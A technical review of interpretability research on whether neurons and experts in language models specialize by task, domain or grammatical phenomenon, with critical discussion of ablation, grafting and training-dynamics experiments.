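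In Switch Transformer, the researchers restricted the routers in the last four layers to either the functional experts for a task or an equal number of other experts. They then trained the routers and the experts' output weights on 128 examples of the task. The table gives average accuracy (%) over eight runs.

| Dataset | All experts | Other experts only | Functional experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
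| CoLA (grammar) | 72.11 | 72.96 | 73.14 |
| MNLI (inference) | 53.94 | 50.94 | 56.24 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 75.83 | 75.18 | 77.24 |
| RTE (inference) | 65.66 | 65.30 | 65.43 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 75.16 | 76.19 | 78.34 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.14 | 76.80 | 78.26 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.79 | 92.10 | 92.53 |
| Average | 73.23 | 72.78 | 74.45 |

Avoiding the functional experts lowered accuracy by only 0.45 points on average. Almost all of this drop came from MNLI, where accuracy fell by 3 points. On the other six datasets the average drop was 0.03 points, and accuracy on CoLA and QNLI rose. The functional experts did better than the others on all seven datasets, so they seem to be a better starting point for learning a task, but the model could learn nearly as well without them. The remaining experts were trained after the restriction, so they may have learned to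 perform functions that the functional experts would otherwise have performed.

The results for T5 and Switch Transformer thus differ greatly in how much each model appears to need its functional experts. The interventions also differed greatly, since T5 was tested with added noise and no further training. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two results.

### Masks that keep or delete single weights

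None of these experiments tests whether removing a module leaves other abilities intact. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber designed a method that does. They argue that grouping whole units by similarity may not be enough to draw meaningful conclusions, so they look for modules made of individual weights. A neuron that serves two skills could use different weights for each.

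One method freezes a trained network and learns a mask for one of its tasks. Each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ·bᵢ, where bᵢ is either 1, which keeps the weight unchanged, or 0, which deletes it. Training adjusts the probability of keeping each weight so that the network still does the task, while a penalty lowers that probability for weights the task doesn't need. The remaining weights form the module.

The researchers test whether a module is exclusive to its task by inverting the mask, which deletes the module and keeps everything else. In a network that can add and multiply, for example, deleting a module used only for addition should ruin addition and leave multiplication intact. If both got worse, that would mean the two tasks share weights. The network would have another way to add if neither were affected.

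Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so a successful mask may produce a subnetwork that does the task differently from the full network. Inverting the mask, which deletes the weights it had kept, is a partial check on this. If the full network never used those weights for the task, deleting them should do little harm.

### Finding modules without naming the skills first

All these methods start from tasks that researchers have chosen. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead let an algorithm group neurons and texts at the same time. They ran three Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on a mixed set of instructions and recorded each neuron's average activation on each text, ignoring its sign. They then rescaled the values so that neurons with generally large activations would not have more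 influence on the grouping.

The algorithm divides the neurons and texts into K modules, each with a set of neurons and a matching set of texts. It tries to maximize the average activation of neurons on texts in their own module, multiplied by a measure of how evenly sized the modules are. Without this measure, the algorithm could produce one huge module and many tiny ones. It moves each neuron to the module that makes the product highest, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

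When Qwen2.5-3B's neurons were grouped into ten modules, a language model's summaries of the texts that most activated each module suggested labels such as algorithmic programming and writing. With 20 modules, programming split into code analysis and software development, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Neurons in the module for retrieving information were mostly in early layers, while those for mathematics and code extended into deeper layers.

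To check whether the modules carry information, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a text's category from its average activation in each module. With 15 modules in the 7B model, and therefore only 15 numbers per text, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time. The best of the ordinary clustering methods they tried reached 79.1%, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on their particular algorithm.

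The algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one module, so the modules can't overlap even if most neurons serve several functions. The word "decoupled" in the title therefore describes this rule more than a discovery about Qwen. Yu and colleagues intend the assignment to represent only a neuron's main function. Their evidence from activations and classification supports claims about prediction. The modules may also reflect subject matter rather than skill.

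### Skills spread across whole weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) report a less favourable result for modules in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They use "module" to mean an entire weight matrix in one layer, such as one of the three in a gated feed-forward network. They pruned Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna separately for each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to list the skills that each dataset's questions required, and combined these lists with the pruning results to link skills to the matrices that mattered for them.

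They then looked for communities of skills that relied on similar matrices and compared these with categories from cognitive science, such as memory and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models at every pruning level. Communities of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills, but each mixture included skills from more than one category.

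The researchers also fine-tuned only the matrices linked to the skills in a set of questions. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equal number of random matrices, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

These results are evidence against large, separate regions for human categories of skill. They provide little evidence about smaller groups of neurons, because each feed-forward matrix contains weights from thousands of neurons. A layer could have one set of neurons for arithmetic and another for social reasoning, and both skills would still depend on the same matrices. The fine-tuning result also concerns where a model can learn, and a model may be able to improve a skill in many places even if it currently relies on only a few.

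### Experts in current mixture-of-experts models

Current mixture-of-experts models divide their layers much more finely than Switch Transformer in these tests, and they usually send each token to several experts. Some studies have found that experts tend to specialize in broad topics such as biology or code. Others have found that routing depends mostly on the token itself or its grammatical role.

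In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that both accounts miss what experts do. They had one language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each was most active, and another check the descriptions on new texts. They measured activity by what an expert adds to the residual stream, because a router can select an expert that then outputs almost nothing. Most descriptions were of narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Such an expert works on one topic but handles only a small part of what the topic requires. The authors call such an operation a task, although it is much narrower than judging sentiment or drawing inferences.

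They also found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. For 58 concepts, they trained classifiers on 1 to 64 neurons from each expert or dense layer and compared the best results. In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger set, while in dense models a single neuron did much worse. The effect was stronger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token.

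The comparison favours the experts in two ways. The best experts are chosen from a much larger pool, and Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Total size is a less likely explanation, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all of its 7 billion.

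Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the accounts based on topics and tokens. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the output on texts from one domain, such as mathematics, medicine or code:

I = ‖V‖·√(Σₜ (pₜaₜ)²)

Here V is the neuron's output weights, aₜ is its activation on token t and pₜ is the weight that the router gives its expert, which is zero if the router doesn't choose the expert. In six models, the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were selected for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and an expected 6.25% for random sets of neurons. As Jaccard indices, the same-domain and different-domain figures are about 41% to 59% and 8% to 13%.

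These domain sets are spread over experts that also serve other domains. An expert counted as enriched for a domain if it held a significantly larger share of the neurons selected only for that domain than expected by chance. Depending on the model, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for an average domain, and they held 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also sent them more tokens from that domain than from others. Because domains can share experts, measuring specialization by whole experts can understate it.

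Common tokens explain part of the overlap between different domains. But when Zhou and colleagues examined only tokens that occur in all domains, most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. Task format also mattered. Neuron sets for multiple-choice questions and for free text on similar content shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 67% and 61% for two samples of the same format. Some of what looks like specialization by skill could therefore be specialization by question format.

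Experts may also specialize by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares experts' average routing weights on Hebrew and English text. By this measure, 56.2% of experts in a base Qwen model showed a measurable preference for one language, compared with only about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

Changing the routing tests whether these preferred experts affect a model's performance. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports mathematics accuracy after raising or lowering the routing weights of experts associated with mathematics. Mixtral scored 82.1% with raised weights and 78.1% with lowered ones, DeepSeek 86.8% and 81.3%, and Qwen 81.6% and 80.4%. The experts seem to help with mathematics, but the models still answered about four in five problems correctly with lowered weights. Lowering an expert's weight is a milder change than removing the expert, so the models may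 depend on these experts more than the differences suggest.

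## When specialization forms in training

Zhang and colleagues also studied when functional experts appear. They pretrained base-size versions of T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch on 40 gigabytes of web text for 200,000 steps. They saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) every 5,000 steps and repeated their predictivity tests on the checkpoints. In both models, the share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. It fluctuated more in Switch Transformer, perhaps because an expert receives no gradient when the router doesn't select it.

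The share of functional experts could stay level even if different experts became functional, so the team also calculated a stabilization score. For one sub-function and one layer, this is Spearman's rank correlation between the neurons' predictivities at two adjacent checkpoints, which are 5,000 steps apart. A score of 1 means that the ranking did not change. The score for experts uses the average predictivity of each expert's neurons instead. Averaged over sub-functions and layers, the experts' score reached 0.9 after about 15% of training (around step 30,000), while the neurons' score reached 0.9 after about 75% (around step 150,000).

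The team concludes that pretraining works from coarse to fine, with the model first settling which experts serve which functions and then learning the detailed functions of individual neurons.

### Why experts might look more stable

An expert's score is an average over many neurons, so it might be more stable simply because it is less noisy. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also scored random groups of neurons, averaging over 1,000 random groupings. These groups stabilized more slowly than the experts.

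A simple model shows what this control can rule out. Suppose a neuron's predictivity is the sum of three independent parts: a lasting part that it shares with its whole group (with variance G), a lasting part of its own (U), and a part that changes from one checkpoint to the next (E). For groups of n neurons, the correlations between two checkpoints are

neurons: (G + U) / (G + U + E)

group averages: (G + U/n) / (G + U/n + E/n)

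Neurons in a random group share nothing, so G is zero and n cancels out. Averaging reduces the noise and the real differences between groups by the same proportion. Random groups are therefore no more stable than single neurons, and averaging alone can't explain the result for experts.

A small shared part changes this. If a layer has 3,072 neurons in 16 experts, n is 192. With G = 0.05, U = 0.95 and E = 1, the correlation is 0.50 for neurons and 0.91 for experts. Yet in this example each neuron's own lasting part is as settled as the part it shares with its group. The control therefore supports the claim that neurons in the same expert share something lasting early in training, but not the claim that neurons acquire their own functions later.

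The T5 result is also limited because the neurons were grouped using the last checkpoint and those groups were applied to all the earlier ones. It doesn't show that grouping the neurons at step 30,000 would have produced the same groups. Switch Transformer's built-in experts avoid this problem, but its router sends every neuron in an expert the same tokens, which may give the neurons a shared function as soon as the routing stabilizes.

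The 75% figure is also hard to interpret because the score measures how fast rankings change. If the learning rate falls during training, any two late checkpoints will be similar, whether or not the neurons have finished specializing. Zhang and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0001 and mention no schedule. A falling rate wouldn't explain why experts reached 0.9 before neurons, but it could affect when neurons reached it. Even at a score of 0.9, rankings can still change a lot over many checkpoints. If the correlation shrank by a factor of 0.9 at every checkpoint, it would be only 0.35 after ten.

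### Checkpoints of open models

Newer studies support the claim that experts are more stable than neurons, but cast doubt on whether neurons eventually stabilize. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to the output, rather than by predictivity, in two mixture-of-experts models with public checkpoints. The table gives median rank correlations.

| Model | Experts, adjacent checkpoints | Neurons, adjacent checkpoints | Neurons, first to last checkpoint |
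|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.990 | 0.939 | 0.337 |
| OpenMoE | 0.916 | 0.842 | 0.450 |

Expert importance here is a sum over neurons, so the comparison between experts and neurons has the same ambiguity as before. The last column doesn't have this ambiguity, and it shows that small changes between checkpoints add up to a large reorganization. Changes in routing can't fully explain this, because neuron rankings also changed between checkpoints where at most 5% of the routing load had moved. But after 20 billion tokens, samples from the same domain already shared far more of their top neurons than samples from different domains. Specialization by domain can evidently appear early and persist while the neurons involved keep changing.

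Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found a similar pattern in OpenCoder-1.5B, which was trained on two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, through 35 checkpoints. For each construct, he selected the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it relative to the same token in another role, such as the word "for" in a comment.

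For 16 constructs, Wilam could also measure the model's loss at positions where the grammar constrains the next token. For most of these, the loss stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the model's dependence on the selected neurons kept growing. At the first checkpoint, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats (a unit of loss) more than removing a random set did. The difference was 0.25 nats at the 4% mark and 0.40 at the end.

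The set of neurons kept changing throughout training for all 169 constructs. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, turnover beyond measurement noise fell from 40% of the set to 30%, but no further. At the end of training, only 14% of the neurons selected 4% of the way through were in the set, and removing the old set did not clearly do more harm than removing a random one. Many neurons left and came back. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and that training moves the model among them.

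Some neurons do last. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The models learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Fixing the neurons at their average activations had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing their activations with those from a subject of the other number had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the other verb.

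In Pythia-1B, 21 neurons were enough at step 18,000. All 21 were in the 42-neuron group from step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final group. The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb were less stable, and none of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This is roughly the reverse of a coarse-to-fine order, although attention heads aren't groups of feed-forward neurons.

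Yao and colleagues chose a few dozen neurons by their effect on the output, while Wilam chose 7,373 by their response. A small, influential core could therefore persist within a much larger set that keeps changing. Wilam also found continuing change in the top 1% of all neurons, but that is still about 1,475 neurons.

The timing also depends on the skill. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the features in early checkpoints of Pythia-1B mainly detect suffixes and irregular plurals, while those in later checkpoints detect more abstract grammatical and semantic patterns. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on addition was only 2% until a final phase of training on curated data, when it rose to 37%. Neurons can hardly be necessary for a skill before the model has it, so specialization does not form at a single point in training.

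Neurons also differ in how narrowly they specialize. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that some units in OLMo-2 come to predict the answers to all the tasks tested, while others do so for only some tasks. A unit's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, correlated strongly with its accuracy on ARC's science questions (0.86), but hardly at all with its accuracy on CSQA's commonsense questions (0.03).

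### Grafting fine-tuned weights

Training after pretraining seems to reorganize neurons less than pretraining does. Zhou and colleagues found that neuron rankings before and after fine-tuning on example answers had a median correlation of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another mixture-of-experts model. In later stages, the correlation was above 0.99.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how little of the change from fine-tuning a model needs to do a task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on 13 tasks, then copied a small selection of the changed weights into the pretrained model. They call this grafting:

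θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

Here θ_pre and θ_ft are the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask γ is 1 for each weight copied from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the grafted model uses 0.34 if that weight's mask entry is 1 and 0.30 if it is 0.

To find the mask, they start with the 0.001% of weights that changed most. They let each mask entry vary continuously between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust it, then take 100 steps to reduce the task's loss. The resulting masks select at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. Grafting does not retrain the selected weights. The table gives accuracy (%) for four of the tasks.

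| Task | Fine-tuned model | Grafted model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| AG News (topics) | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 88.0 | 84.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 81.8 | 78.0 |

With the larger of two training-set sizes, grafting one weight in 10,000 recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task. This measure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On MNLI, where guessing gets about 33%, the grafted model still kept 92% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing.

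### Locating a change and locating a skill

Grafting locates a small change that is sufficient for a skill, but the skill may depend on much more of the model. Suppose a pretrained neuron already separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, but its activation has little effect on whether the model answers "Positive". Fine-tuning could fix this by adjusting a few weights in later layers. Grafting would find those weights, but the model would still need the rest of its weights to process the review. This is plausible for RoBERTa, in which Wang and colleagues found neurons that separated the labels of some tasks well even with random prompts.

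A comparison by Panigrahi and colleagues supports this distinction. When they set the unselected weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed at the task even when they kept 90% of its weights. The tiny graft is sufficient only because the rest of the pretrained model is intact.

The location of the change also depends on the training method. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. AdamW, a more common optimizer, produced similarly accurate models, but no sparse graft worked well in them. Sparse grafts worked again when the researchers penalized the total size of the weight changes during fine-tuning. A model can therefore acquire much the same skill through a concentrated or a widespread change.

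In another experiment, they fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together and found a separate mask for each. The masks hardly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of specialization because two random sets of 5,000 weights out of 100 million would share only 0.25 weights on average. The effects of the grafts are better evidence. Each graft mainly improved its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the grafts for a group of tasks recovered about 70% of the accuracy gains on that group without helping most other tasks.

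### Interference between tasks

Neurons may specialize because separate neurons keep tasks from interfering with one another. Han and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. The first can occur during processing, when a model may need to represent several things at once, such as a character's motives and the path of a bullet in a detective story, and signals that share neurons can mix. The second can occur during learning, when an update that improves one skill damages another that uses the same weights.

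The effect on learning follows from how gradient descent works. If a small step with learning rate η reduces the loss on task A, the loss on task B changes by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If the tasks depend on different weights, the dot product is zero and the step leaves B approximately unchanged. If they share weights, the step harms B when the gradients oppose each other and helps B when they agree. Avoiding interference therefore favours separate neurons only where tasks conflict. A neuron that detects plural nouns, for example, could be useful for many tasks.

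Activation sparsity can provide some of this protection. When a ReLU neuron is inactive on all of task B's inputs, the gradient of B's loss with respect to that neuron's weights is zero. Updating those weights for task A then doesn't change the model's outputs on B, as long as the neuron stays inactive on B's inputs.

Han and colleagues suggest interference as an explanation for specialization but don't test it. They argue that saving energy, a common explanation for specialization in the brain, can't be the reason in language models because the loss function doesn't penalize active neurons. But interference isn't the only remaining explanation, because training makes neurons inactive even on random data with no skills to separate. Some of the conditions for specialization can therefore arise without any conflict between skills.

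Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether forcing tasks to use separate weights prevents forgetting. They trained a model on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2. For each new task, they updated only the weights in that task's grafting region that didn't belong to an earlier task's region. The table gives final accuracy (%).

| Training | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
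| One task after another, all weights | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| One task after another, separate weights | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

Ordinary sequential training lowered the QNLI score by about 20 points, and separating the weights prevented most of this loss. However, the evaluation made forgetting impossible, because the researchers tested each task with only the weight changes for that task and earlier ones, and reset all other weights to their pretrained values. The QNLI test therefore excluded the changes for AG News and SST-2. The experiment shows that skills can be stored in separate weights, but not whether they interfere with each other when all the changes are present.

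Panigrahi and colleagues' comparison of single-task and multi-task training comes closer to testing whether interference causes specialization. With AdamW and no penalty on weight changes, sparse grafts failed in models trained on one task but worked in the model trained on eight. They speculate that having to do several tasks well encourages a model to localize its skills. But the eight-task model also trained on more data. It was about as accurate as the single-task models, so there was no visible interference. Separation could have prevented the interference, or the tasks may never have conflicted much. Training models on equal amounts of data from pairs of tasks that conflict to different degrees would help to distinguish these explanations. If interference causes specialization, the pairs that conflict more should share fewer neurons.

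## Separate neurons for language and for kinds of reasoning

Brain-imaging studies have found that the areas of the human brain that process language are largely separate from those that handle arithmetic, logic or other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for the same division in language models. To find the language areas, neuroscientists compare brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models the same material, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and scored each unit by

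t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / standard error of the difference

using the size of each activation and ignoring its sign. They treated the highest-scoring units, between 0.125% and 1% of the total, as the model's language network.

A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, not a feed-forward neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 of them, 4,096 for each of its 32 layers. Many neurons and attention heads write to the same coordinate, so setting it to zero erases everything that earlier layers have added to it.

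The table gives accuracy (%) after zero ablation, averaged over the ten models tested this way. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. BLiMP checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing scores 50%.

| Units set to zero | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
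| Top 0.125% for language | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| Random 0.125% | 80.4 | 82.5 | 56.2 |
| Top 1% for language | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| Random 1% | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

The averages combine models with very different results. In Gemma-2B, zeroing 46 units lowered BLiMP accuracy from 81.1% to 56.3%, while zeroing 163 units in Llama-3.1-8B lowered it by only 2.3 points.

These results support the claim that models need the selected units, but not that they need them only for language. Without the top 1%, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. They didn't measure how ablating these units affects performance on mathematics or reasoning about beliefs.

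Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the selected units form a language network. Language models have a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that searching for large differences in activation is likely to select these units, and that zeroing them would impair almost everything the model does.

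The t-statistic partly avoids this problem, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its score unchanged. But an outlier unit might still be reliably more active on sentences than on non-words, and a comparison with random units doesn't rule this out. Zeroing other units with similarly large activations would be a better control.

### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more contrasts from brain imaging. For mathematical reasoning, they compared 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record. They then zeroed the top 1% of units for each contrast.

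Zeroing the selected units hurt performance more than zeroing random units in only three of ten models on difficult mathematics problems, and in four on questions about false beliefs. The clearest mathematical case was Phi-3.5-Mini, whose accuracy fell from 40.3% to 32.1% when the selected units were zeroed, compared with 41.6% after zeroing random units. In Qwen2.5-3B, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 39.8%, and zeroing random units lowered it to 39.4%.

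The tests were unlikely to find a specialized network in some of these models. Falcon-7B answered 24.8% of the four-option mathematics questions correctly before any ablation, about what guessing would give, so ablation could not reveal a loss of skill. Ten stories of each kind are also very few for ranking tens of thousands of units, and the method selects a top 1% even if no unit responds to false beliefs. The results therefore do not show whether the other models have separate units for reasoning.

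### Different rules of grammar, different units

Language may also be too broad a category. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of unit to study 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they took 1,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP and selected the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

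The selection was stable. When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon into halves and repeated the search on each, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for random sets. When they instead labelled a random half of a phenomenon's grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", the two searches shared only about 1%. This is some evidence against the outlier explanation, because a unit that ranked highly on any contrast would have appeared in both searches.

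Ablating a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on new examples of it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B. Losses weren't significantly larger for phenomena with more stable sets of units, so how consistently units respond is not a good guide to how much accuracy depends on them.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the sets of units for different phenomena. They report the share of units in common, and the last column of the table shows this share converted to an approximate Jaccard index.

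| Phenomena compared | Shared units (%) | Jaccard index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both determiner-noun agreement ("these books") | 68.9 | 53 |
| Both subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") | 40.3 | 25 |
| Both anaphor agreement ("Mary saw herself") | 23.1 | 13 |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15.3–23.2 | 8–13 |
| Agreement and another area of grammar | 5.7–8.2 | 3–4 |

Agreement phenomena stand out as a group, while phenomena in some other categories, such as quantifier use, shared few units even with one another. No unit belonged to the sets for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, belonged to 52. This is evidence against a general-purpose set of grammar units, at least among the top 1%.

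It's less clear that the shared units respond to agreement itself. In a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but not its grammar. Of the units that responded to these replacements, 13.3% were also agreement units. They regard this as evidence that agreement units mainly track grammar, because the overlap is slightly lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement. But it is higher than the overlap between agreement and other areas of grammar, so some of the shared units may respond to changes in nouns and verbs.

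Agreement units also overlapped across languages in Gemma. English shared 10.0% of them with Russian and 2.2% with Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated each phenomenon's units only while testing that phenomenon, so the ablation tests don't establish whether the models rely on the shared units. The researchers say that finding out will take further interventions.

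### Formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division between the formal skill of producing well-formed language and the functional skill of using language to reason or recall facts. Their five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented noun. The functional tasks included remembering which object is in which box and naming a country's capital.

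Instead of ranking units, they looked for a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the connections with the largest estimated effects and gave all the others the values they would have on an altered input with a different answer. A circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the full model's score on the task, m_∅ is its score when every connection has the altered values, and m_C is the circuit's score. If the full model scores 4.0 and the fully altered one −4.0, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 0.85. This was the minimum the researchers required, and they chose the smallest circuit that reached it.

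The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for pairs with one of each. Nearly all pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks.

A difference in size between two circuits also limits how high their index can be. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely within the second, their index would be 0.24 (0.71/3.00).

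The division was clearer in a second comparison, in which Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. Two circuits can therefore be good at similar tasks without sharing many connections. The separation is only partial, and it reveals little about individual neurons because the circuits treat each feed-forward layer as one component. Two tasks could use the same connection to a layer but different neurons inside it.

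### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues carried out a similar comparison with individual feed-forward neurons, in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided their 46 tasks into four domains that correspond to different networks in the human brain:

- **Language (8 tasks):** mostly grammatical agreement, along with tasks such as naming the category that sapphires belong to.
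- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks):** arithmetic, logic, and short programming problems.
- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, whether an object floats or sinks, or bounces or breaks.
- **Social reasoning (9 tasks):** emotions, beliefs, relationships and social norms.

The assignment of tasks to domains is partly a hypothesis, because nobody has tested many of these particular tasks in a brain scanner.

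For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every neuron at the last token before the answer. They selected the 0.1% that contributed most to the correct answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They used only problems where the model answered both versions correctly, and left out a task if the model did so on fewer than 60% of its pairs.

Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. An index of 12.9% sounds low, but if two sets are the same size, the share of neurons they have in common is

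share = 2J / (1 + J)

This gives about 23% within domains and 6% across them. Random sets of 0.1% would have an index of about 0.05%, so tasks from different domains still overlap about 60 times more than chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 1,769 selected neurons per task, two tasks share about 390 neurons if they belong to the same domain and about 90 if they don't. Random sets of that size would share about two. Tasks therefore overlap more within a domain than across domains, but the domains do not have entirely separate neurons.

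When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups using only how much their neurons overlapped, the groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers. Only language also had a substantial number of neurons in early layers.

To test whether the models used these neurons, Han and colleagues selected them on one task and ablated them during another. They did this by replacing each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The difference was clear in all six models.

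The following table breaks the results down by domain. Overlap is the Jaccard index (%), and losses are in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
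| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning has a large influence on the average loss of 25.9 points, because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 pairs within domains. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points.

This experiment directly tested whether each domain's neurons are needed only by that domain. The evidence is strongest for language neurons, since ablating them hardly affected other domains. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons harmed performance in other domains about a quarter as much as in physical reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference in overlap was statistically significant, but the difference in ablation losses was not. The p-values were 0.074 for the harm to other domains from ablating social-reasoning neurons and 0.146 for the harm to social reasoning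 from ablating other domains' neurons.

### What the language neurons do

Ablating Han and colleagues' language neurons lowered scores in other domains by half a point, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues believe that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. The two studies selected different sets of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which differ in almost every respect that matters for reading. Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to phrases such as "The key" and "The keys", which differ only in number. This method misses any neuron that is equally active on both phrases, even if the model needs it to read them.

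Han and colleagues' language neurons are therefore mainly neurons that help choose the right word or word form. The group is even narrower because five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. A model has to understand a physics question to answer it, and the neurons it needs for this may be missing from all four groups, so the results don't show that understanding language is separate from reasoning.

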